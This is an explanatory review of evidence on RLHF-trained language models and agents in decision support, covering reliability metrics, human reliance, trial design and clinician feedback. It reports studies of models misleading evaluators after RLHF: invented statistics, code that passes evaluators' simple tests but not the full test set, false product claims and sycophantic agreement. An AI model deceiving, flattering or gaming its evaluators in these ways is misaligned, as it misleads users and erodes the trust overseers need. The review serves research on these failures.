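# RLHF and LLM agents in decision support: the evidence on reliability

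## Decision support, language models and the meaning of reliability

A decision support system is software that informs or proposes a decision for which a person remains responsible. Hospitals have used such systems for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as warning that two drugs interact, reminding staff that a test is overdue, or providing a standard set of orders for a common condition. Benefits offices, courts and armed forces have their own versions. Many newer systems run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that have learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. An LLM agent is an LLM that takes several steps towards a goal, such as asking questions, searching records or calling other software. The commercial models behind most of these tools have also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training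 that favours outputs people are likely to rate highly.

Reliability in decision support requires more than being usually right, which is what people ordinarily mean by a reliable adviser. Someone still has to understand the advice, judge it and act on it, and a failure at any of those steps can make good advice useless.

### Who receives the advice

In the most familiar arrangement, the system advises a professional, such as a doctor, caseworker or military planner, who weighs the advice against their training, experience and the case file. The safeguard is that this person can spot a bad suggestion.

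American medical regulation relies on that safeguard. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must be intended to support health care professionals and to let them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Being able to review a recommendation doesn't ensure that a tired doctor at the end of a shift will do so.

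When a chatbot advises a member of the public, no professional is involved. Someone with a bad headache who asks whether to go to hospital has to decide which symptoms to mention and then judge the answer. A doctor would ask about a stiff neck, which the patient may not know is important. FDA's existing digital health policies continue to apply to software for patients or caregivers that meets the definition of a device.

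An agent that gathers evidence before proposing an action changes the job of the person who reviews the proposal. The agent searches the records and fetches test results itself, rather than working from a finished summary of the case, and then drafts, say, a drug order for a clinician to approve or reject. If it missed a record, the proposal may show no sign of the gap. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, therefore want tests of agents to cover how well they navigate a complex environment as well as the quality of each output. Some definitions of an agent leave almost no role for a human. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as working "with little to no human oversight". In decision support a person still signs off, but how well this guards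 against errors depends on what that person can see.

### Five things a test can measure

- Accuracy of the system alone: the share of cases in which its answer matches a reference answer, often one that a panel of experts has agreed on.
- Calibration: agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of the answers that carry 80% confidence, 80% should be right.
- Consistency: the same decision when someone runs the same case again or rewords it.
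- Accuracy of the assisted person: how often people decide correctly with the system, which means little without the figure for the same sort of people unaided.
- Outcomes: what happened afterwards, such as whether the patient recovered or the claimant received the right benefit.

It would be convenient if a good score on one of these carried over to the rest. Mostly it doesn't.

Accuracy can be misleading even when the only concern is whether a model's answers are correct. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in only 5% of clinical notes. A model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has the condition.

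An accurate system can still be poorly calibrated. A system that is right 90% of the time but attaches 99% confidence to every answer is badly overconfident. If it attached 90% confidence to every answer instead, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures would not help a user find the one answer in ten that needs a second look. That requires discrimination, which means higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores discrimination separately from calibration.

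Consistency is also different from accuracy. Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time, but one always fails on the same fifth of cases, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any case. Staff can learn which cases to keep away from the first system. With the second, no category of case is safe, and running a case again may reverse the advice. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average score doesn't show this difference. They measured 15 models on two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Consistency alone is not enough either, since a system that recommends an ambulance for every complaint is perfectly consistent but often wrong.

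A model can perform much better alone than the people it assists. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested three models on ten written medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. In the transcripts, two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got advice to seek emergency care. The researchers present this pair as an extreme case, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

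A better decision doesn't always lead to a better outcome. A doctor may choose the right drug in a written exercise, but in a clinic the pharmacy may have run out, the patient may never come back, or the illness may have been about to pass anyway. McKinney and colleagues describe a trade-off in which death rates matter a great deal but depend on many things besides the software, while measures closer to the software are easier to attribute to it but matter less. Researchers often settle for a process measure, such as the quality of a clinical note, which captures how someone made or recorded a decision. Process measures are reasonable to study, but they aren't evidence that patients got better.

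### Overreliance and underreliance: a worked example

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring right advice. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is a feeling or attitude towards the system. A clinician can distrust a tool and still follow it for lack of time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) stresses this difference because researchers have often measured trust when they wanted to know about reliance.

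An example with invented numbers shows how the two errors add up. An adviser is right on 90% of questions. A person working alone is right on 50%. The person follows right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time, and otherwise answers alone, with the usual 50% chance of success. (The questions need more than two possible answers. With a plain yes or no, anyone who rejects a wrong answer lands on the right one.) Assisted accuracy is then

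0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.785, or 78.5%.

Suppose a person gets advice on 1,000 questions, and the advice is right on 900 of them. The person follows it on 630 of those and rejects it on 270, but still gets 135 of the 270 right. On the 100 questions where the advice is wrong, the person follows it on 60 and rejects it on 40, getting 20 of the 40 right. That makes 785 correct answers. Of the 215 mistakes, 135 come from rejecting good advice, 60 from following bad advice, and 20 from rejecting bad advice but still getting the question wrong.

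So the person does far better than they would alone, but clearly worse than the adviser. The table varies the two habits and keeps everything else the same.

| Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Assisted accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 78.5% |
| 90% | 60% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 60% | 92.0% |
| 70% | 20% | 80.5% |
| 70% | 0% | 81.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 74.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

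Following right advice more often helps a lot: each extra ten percentage points add 4.5 points of accuracy. Catching wrong advice helps much less, at half a point for every ten, and a person who caught every piece of wrong advice would gain only three points. The reason is simply that right advice is nine times as common here. Write *p* for the adviser's accuracy, *h* for the person's accuracy alone, and *r* and *w* for the rates of following right and wrong advice. Assisted accuracy is

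*p*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)*h*,

so a gain in *r* counts *p*(1 − *h*) times over and a cut in *w* counts (1 − *p*)*h* times. With an adviser who is right only 60% of the time, those weights are 0.3 and 0.2, and catching errors matters nearly as much as accepting good advice. If the adviser's accuracy drops below about 46%, this person would do better with no advice at all.

The bottom two rows of the table show the effects of general scepticism and of no checking at all. A warning that makes people more sceptical of everything, cutting both rates by ten points, lowers accuracy by four points. A person who accepts every answer unread reaches 90%, well above the careful person in the top row, despite following all 100 wrong answers in 1,000. Good assisted accuracy therefore doesn't prove that anyone is checking. The calculation also weights every mistake equally. If one of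 those wrong answers leads to a patient with a brain bleed being sent home, half a point of accuracy is a poor measure of the value of catching it.

Ideally, people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Nobody seems to have a dependable way of producing it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured it objectively. Interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results may not apply well to specialists.

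Real data show the same overall pattern as the example, in which the person with advice did better than the person alone but worse than the adviser. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI, using a standardized effect size, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of scores. People with AI scored 0.53 of that spread above people alone, and 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same three researchers, had found the same pattern across 106 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI.

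There are good reasons to doubt that this always holds. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents also did the searching and extracted the data, and the researchers made only small checks. Combinations of person and system did better when the two divided the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory.

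Reliance is harder to measure in a real experiment than in an invented one. If a doctor and a system both diagnose pneumonia, there is no way to know whether the doctor relied on the system, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. Experimenters get round this by asking for an answer before the advice and again after it. They then count overreliance only when someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one. In the invented example, the person followed wrong advice on 60 questions but would have been right alone on about 30 of them, so the stricter definition counts about 30 cases of overreliance instead of 60.

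Reliance is harder to judge in a conversation. A chatbot may offer arguments for both options, or a sound argument for a bad conclusion, and its influence can build up over many messages without the user accepting or rejecting anything at any one point. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest judging reliance by results, so that someone overrelies if they use the model and don't get the outcome they wanted. This definition suits open-ended tasks with no correct answer, but it seems too broad for medical or legal decisions, because a patient who followed sound advice and was unlucky would count as overreliant.

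### Trials, control groups and uncertainty

To learn whether a tool helps, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. A randomized trial makes this possible by assigning the tool by chance, so that the groups are similar on average in everything else, including factors nobody recorded. If doctors choose for themselves whether to use the tool, a difference between users and non-users might reflect only the users' enthusiasm for new software.

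A trial's result depends partly on what the control group uses instead of the tool. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three models or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge. The trial therefore compares chatbots with people's usual methods, which is a tougher test than comparing them with nothing. Trials that compare doctors with a model, or a model alone with a model plus a doctor, measure something different.

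Trials in clinics often randomize doctors or whole institutions instead of patients, since a doctor who has learned something from the tool can't unlearn it for the next patient. These trials lose some statistical power because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. A thousand such patients provide less information than a thousand unconnected ones.

In blinded review, reviewers judge decisions without knowing which were made with AI assistance, so their opinion of AI can't bias their scores. Blinding isn't always complete, because a reviewer may recognise a chatbot's prose in a clinical note.

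Chance affects every trial result, and a confidence interval shows roughly how much. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% interval from 1.45 to 2.13. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the whole interval is above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A statistically significant difference isn't always important, though, because in a very large sample even one too small for any patient to notice can be significant. It is at least as common a mistake to read a non-significant result as proof of no difference. The trial may just have been too small, and if its interval runs from a large benefit to a moderate harm,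 the question is still open.

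## How training on human ratings changes advice

After pretraining, a language model has learned only to predict the next piece of text. If someone asks it about chest pain, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions like those on a health forum. Further training makes it answer questions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback determines much of what its answers are like.

### The procedure step by step

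*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. First, in supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct version to copy. Most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better, so developers next collect comparisons.

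A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. Someone asked who the South African president is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this was true as of the model's last update and a suggestion to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, but the choice doesn't record whether that was for the correct name, the caution or the extra length.

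Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score, *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

If two answers have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices as closely as possible. Only the gaps matter, since adding ten to every score would change none of the predictions. A reward of 4 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers, and it is not the probability that the answer is right.

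In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one called proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. With no limit on this, the model may drift a long way and exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore charge a price for drifting from the fine-tuned starting model. The aim is to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

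The KL divergence measures how much the trained model's answers differ from the original model's. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become, averaged over all the trained model's answers. If nothing has changed, it is zero. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

In an invented example, a prompt has two possible answers, a right one and a wrong one that reads more smoothly. The raters are short of time and often miss the error, so they choose the wrong answer in 73% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 1 and the right answer 0. The starting model gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. With β at 0.5, the objective is highest when the model gives it 76% of the time. Expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.76, and subtracting the penalty of 0.22 leaves 0.54. Giving the wrong answer every time would raise the reward to 1 but the penalty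 to 0.60, leaving only 0.40. If the developers halve β to 0.25, the best rate for the wrong answer becomes 96%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses an idealized solution in which training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(gap/β). Real training algorithms only approximate this solution. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is the square of the raters' own odds, so a clear but far from unanimous preference among raters can become the model's normal behaviour.

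RLHF trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer, so whether an answer is true affects training only through the raters' choices. When raters can recognise the right answer, training favours it as strongly as it favours anything else they prefer, which is the argument for using RLHF. Experts can catch more errors in their field than other raters can, but even a clinical reviewer who prefers AI-assisted notes may be responding partly to their polish.

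### An experiment on convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. It compared models of about 7 billion parameters before and after RLHF on two tasks. Because the models were small and the experiment is now two years old, it is best read as a test of the mechanism.

In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), a question about it, and two possible answers. It had to choose one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program that would pass a full set of tests, 34 on average.

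The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One was general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The other was trained on people's judgments of arguments on this particular task. There weren't enough human ratings for programming, so the researchers watched how their participants checked programs. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests in the set. This imitates a hurried human checker quite well, but the programming result comes from a simulated rater.

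Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to questions about a passage they could see, with three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written each answer, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positives, before → after |
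|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the settings. Wen and colleagues counted a false positive when an evaluator accepted a wrong answer, and only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

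The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness instead of one that imitated human approval. Accuracy then improved, and false positives rose much less. The problem therefore seems to be the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

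The evaluators' comments help explain how the answers misled them. Before RLHF, the reading-comprehension model might begin by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which was easy to spot. Afterwards, it kept to one answer and supported it with invented statistics or selectively chosen quotations. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people look for first. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its error was easier to catch because the program's structure made it visible. Busy professionals check advice in much the same way, by looking for familiar mistakes and trying a few simple cases.

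### The rerun with the full story

The experiment had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the story that the questions were about, so they could reward correct answers only by accident. During training, the language model was given only the opening of each story, and GPT-4o estimated that in about 86–88% of examples this didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

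When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already chose "B" in 88.5% of cases.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on the story. But even without the story, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't recur. Something about the newer model or the prompts had removed that pattern, and the rerun can't show which.

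Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges with little time also work from limited information. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions this limit, and that a developer would normally treat it as a bug.

The critics have the stronger argument about what the experiment shows for ordinary RLHF, and the size of those false-positive increases shouldn't be applied to a commercial model. But people did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained with a reward model that didn't have the story and so couldn't check the facts. A similar situation could plausibly arise in decision support, when someone rates advice about a patient without seeing the patient's records.

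The rerun covered only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how convincing those errors were. In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings, and that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. They didn't repeat the training with those problems fixed.

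### Confidence before and after training

RLHF can make a model more accurate and worse calibrated at the same time, as the formula for the objective shows. Take a kind of question on which a model gives answer A with probability 70% and answer B with probability 30%, and A really is right 70% of the time. The model is well calibrated. Suppose the reward model scores A one point higher because it is usually right. At β = 0.5, training pushes the probability of A to about 95%. The model's accuracy goes up from 58% to 68%, because it gives the better answer more often, but it now puts 95% on an answer that is right only 70% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and real training is messier.)

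A model's statements can also differ from its internal probabilities. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated shop, where a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only prices. The assistant has a table of product details, which may record the feature as present, record it as absent, or leave it blank. The researchers compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded customer satisfaction, using 1,200 scenarios for each of the three cases.

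| The assistant's information | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, about 73% of the assistant's positive claims had support in its own table. After RLHF, adding up the rows gives about 39%. A "yes" from the assistant therefore became much less reliable, but a customer who has only the claim to go on could not tell this from the wording.

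Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and measured the probability it gave each option. These probabilities didn't deteriorate the way its claims did. The researchers conclude that training made what the model told customers less consistent with its internal estimates, but changed the estimates themselves comparatively little. Training may have left the multiple-choice answers mostly unchanged because it rewarded only the sales conversations.

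The shop experiment was a hard test of honesty because it rewarded immediate satisfaction and the product was always the cheapest, so the customer most wanted to hear good news about it. Another language model classified the claims, and in the same research human annotators often disagreed about subtler forms of misleading language, though the shop experiment used simpler categories. The result shows how strongly a badly chosen reward can affect a small model, but it would be a mistake to treat 84.5% as typical of medical or legal assistants.

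It is less certain that ordinary raters push models towards overconfidence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they do, because they prefer fluent, complete answers and penalize admissions of uncertainty. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. In the PRISM example, the rater preferred the answer that advised checking a recent source. This is only one example, and that answer was also the correct one, but it suggests that raters may accept caution more readily when it accompanies an answer than when it replaces one.

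In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators rated their confidence in each judgment. After RLHF, more of them accepted wrong arguments in the reading task with 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the student evaluators knew how easy it is to miss a bug. Wen and colleagues advise against reading these figures as true probabilities, since their bonus scheme discouraged people from choosing "unsure".

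### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A caseworker might ask, "This claimant is over the limit, isn't she?" and get a yes because the question suggests that answer. Shapira and colleagues distinguish this from ignorance, where the model would be wrong however the question was phrased. A sycophantic model gets the answer wrong because the user has signalled a false belief.

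Raters' preferences are one likely source of models' tendency to agree with users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training against reward models built on such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful and more likely to agree with the user.

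Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes this worse. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Average e^(*r*/β) over the agreeing answers and call it *m*₁, do the same for the other answers and call it *m*₀, and let *Z* be the average over all answers. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*.

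The sign depends only on whether *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀, or roughly on whether agreement earns more reward than correction. A few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make *m*₁ larger even if most agreeing answers score badly, so averages can be misleading. This matters more when β is low.

Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), training has little effect on a model that rarely agrees with the false belief. With a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.5, a model that starts by agreeing 30% of the time ends at 76%, as in the earlier example, while one that starts at 1% ends at about 7%. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on questions where the model's knowledge is weak, which are often the ones on which a professional would want a second opinion.

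In experiments across several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that agreement often earned higher rewards than disagreement, and that the difference predicted the direction in which behaviour moved. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. Their version keeps sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level while changing the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy the starting model already had. Using it on real conversations would presumably also require a reliable way to tell which user beliefs are false.

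The best-known failure in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, the updated model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite published accounts, including OpenAI's, that blame such lapses on overweighting short-term preference signals during training.

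Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid annotators. An annotator has instructions and usually no stake in the answer, whereas a user may click "thumbs up" simply because they are pleased to hear that their plan is a good one.

Sycophancy also appears when a user argues back. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested models with several kinds of rebuttal. Casually confident rebuttals were the most persuasive, changing the model's answer 84.5% of the time. Models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, but only by 17.1 percentage points. Rebuttals that set out their full reasoning led to better corrections than those that gave less or none. If a doctor tests a recommendation by objecting to it and the system backs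 down, the doctor has learned very little about whether the recommendation was wrong.

These rebuttal tests measure only what models do. Whether the user then makes a worse decision depends on how much they already know and whether anyone else checks the case.

### What can be put down to RLHF

The evidence in favour of RLHF also reflects what raters and reward models can detect. Liu and colleagues explain that developers adopted RLHF because models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning could still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. RLHF was central to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model designed to follow instructions. The rise from 49% to 72% in the corrected reading experiment shows that training against a general model of human preferences can improve factual accuracy when the relevant text is available.

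Higher ratings alone are weaker evidence of helpfulness when a model is trained with RLHF, because RLHF optimizes for raters' approval. In the original experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. Even if people prefer a new model's advice, its accuracy needs to be checked separately.

To attribute a fault to RLHF, researchers need to test the same model before and after it, on the same questions. Wen and colleagues did this, as did Liang and colleagues, but only with small models. Companies rarely offer the pre-RLHF version of a commercial model, so a hospital study that uses a finished product can find that it is sycophantic, but not which stage of training made it so. Shapira and colleagues describe even the existing research on RLHF as mostly observational, and say it often leaves unclear whether the reward, the optimization algorithm or the two together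 caused the change.

Current models also go through other kinds of preference training and reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues cover three:

- In direct preference optimization, developers train the language model straight from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The raters' biases can still get in.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model does the judging, so its tastes matter as well.
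- In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model earns reward for passing a check such as a mathematical proof or a set of software tests. A rater's liking for agreement has no direct route in, though the check itself may be badly designed.

Some of these problems exist before RLHF. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers from models that hadn't yet gone through RLHF. In the simulated shop before RLHF, the model claimed a feature was present in about one in five cases where its table was blank.

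Prompts can cause similar behaviour in a model after training. Liang and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to mislead). Telling a model that the user's interests conflicted with those of the organization deploying it increased every form of misleading language they studied. A benefits office that instructs its assistant to keep claimants satisfied, or to keep costs down, might therefore get slanted advice even from a well-trained model.

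## Decision aids trained on feedback from their own users or experts

A hospital that buys a commercial chatbot usually gets a model already trained with RLHF on ratings from people who mostly weren't judging medical advice. The hospital or its supplier could train the model further on ratings from the doctors who will use it. Those doctors would know the work and could check the patient's records, but their time is expensive and they have patients to see.

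Robotics researchers face the same problem when a robot shares a workshop with people, because the people who rate it are also busy with something else. Such a robot isn't a decision support system, though, since it acts on its own.

### Ratings from people at work

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, screened 199 records published between 2020 and 2025 and included 20 publications. Each study had to train a robot for a specific task with feedback from real people, and to measure effects on both the robot and the person. The robots included some that find their way through busy spaces and an arm that helps people drink. They collected four main kinds of feedback:

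- Preferences, where a person chooses between robot behaviours. Someone has to select the options first, and the selection affects the answers.
- Ratings, either thumbs up or down or a number on a scale.
- Corrections, which signal that the robot did something wrong and sometimes how badly.
- Demonstrations, where a person shows the right movement and software works out how far the robot's own movement differs.

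People often gave this feedback on a screen, but some studies used speech, cameras, body sensors or brain signals. To measure human effort, researchers mostly counted how many pieces of feedback people gave. Some measured the time per question or used a questionnaire about mental workload, typically the NASA Task Load Index. A count is a crude measure, since ten clicks on a thumbs-up button may take less effort than one careful comparison. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured whether people felt safe. Most studies had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones didn't recruit people representative of the intended users.

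Coroiu and colleagues then tested whether the system or the user should decide when the user gives a rating. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and sorted objects from crates by colour for up to 15 minutes, while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates. A pop-up asked whether the robot had kept enough distance from others, and they answered with a thumbs up or down. The pop-up appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt in the system-initiated group, while participants in the user-initiated group opened it whenever they liked.

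| | System-initiated | User-initiated |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Average ratings per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Average share of thumbs up | 93% | 78% |

The groups didn't clearly differ in mental workload or in time per rating. Coroiu and colleagues conclude that the prompts produced more data without extra effort. That seems a little generous, because nine ratings take longer than five if the time per rating is about the same.

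Participants filled in a questionnaire after the session about how safe they had felt, and the user-initiated ratings matched their answers better than the system-initiated ones did. For each extra unit on the normalized safety scale, the odds of a thumbs up were about 2.9 times as high in the user-initiated group, but only 1.07 times as high in the system-initiated group. With so few participants, the size of this difference is very uncertain, and the ratio between the two figures could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.7.

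The researchers also suggest that user-initiated ratings were more sensitive to physical danger, but their estimates give little support to this. As the risk of a collision with the participant rose, thumbs-down ratings became slightly more common in the system-initiated group and, if anything, slightly less common in the user-initiated group. The interval for that difference includes zero.

The experiment has other limitations. The prompts appeared just as the robot finished a task, which may have made people more generous. The robot also stopped automatically before any collision, so its distance was always literally "sufficient". The participants were staff at the researchers' own institute. The experiment compared the ratings with a questionnaire but didn't retrain the robot on them, so it can't show which kind of feedback would produce a safer robot.

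### How much a rating can teach

A thumbs up is quick to give but carries little information, particularly when nearly every rating is a thumbs up. If a share *p* of ratings are positive, the most information one rating can carry, in bits, is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

That is 1 bit when thumbs up and thumbs down are equally common, and zero when everyone always gives a thumbs up. With the averages from the experiment, a system-initiated rating carries at most about 0.37 bits and a user-initiated one about 0.76. Multiplying by the number of ratings gives roughly 3.4 bits per person for the system-initiated group and 4.0 for the user-initiated group. So the smaller set of ratings could hold slightly more information. (This is only a rough upper limit, because it counts careless clicks as information and treats every rating as independent.)

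A rating on a ten-point scale can carry up to 3.3 bits of information, but people may use the scale inconsistently, which adds noise. Developers can also ask about cases where an answer would change what the model does. Either way, they must balance the effort each answer takes against the number of answers needed.

When users choose when to give feedback, some never give any. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of the 48 people who finished the experiment for this reason. A worse problem for decision aids is that users can only report mistakes they notice. Someone in a workshop can tell when a robot comes uncomfortably close, but a doctor who accepts a wrong dose because it looks reasonable has no reason to press thumbs down, and may well press thumbs up.

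### Why radiologists' ratings are scarce

Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decoding large language models for radiology* that the need for substantial feedback from radiologists has held back adoption of RLHF in the field. Radiology seems well suited to RLHF because radiologists write reports all day and can judge their quality, but to compare two drafts properly, a radiologist has to look at the scan and check both for missing and invented findings. If three radiologists each spent three minutes on each of 5,000 pairs, the work would take 750 hours in total.

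Developers struggle to get radiologists' time even for testing models, which takes far fewer cases than training them. Only four of the 14 models in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* had any human evaluation, typically by two to four radiologists.

Many developers therefore replace the radiologist with something cheaper:

- *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) uses automated metrics to pick the preferred report, by comparing generated reports with the original one.
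- Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025), in *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, made training pairs by random sampling and report gains of up to 5% on clinical metrics.
- *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* uses an automated evaluator to find poor reports, then trains the model to prefer the original. It is meant to catch errors such as attaching the size of a gallbladder to the gallstones inside it.

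These methods still depend on radiologists or other doctors, who wrote many of the original reports, but they use automated rewards instead of asking doctors which drafts they prefer. These rewards can fail in ways a person would spot immediately. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one reward improved only its own score and produced very short reports. Other rewards in the same experiment improved all the metrics, so automated feedback can still be useful, but someone has to read the reports to check whether it worked.

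### Models tuned on clinicians' judgments

In the largest effort of this kind, *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 medical questions that people had put to general chatbots, each with two answers, and had three physicians choose the better answer to each question. The three, drawn from a group of 111, were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs. On the rest they split two to one, so the majority choice overruled one physician. This means that two physicians agreed about 70% of the time. Kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.47. The physicians matched the original users' choices only 60–64% of the time, so expert ratings differ from ordinary ones.

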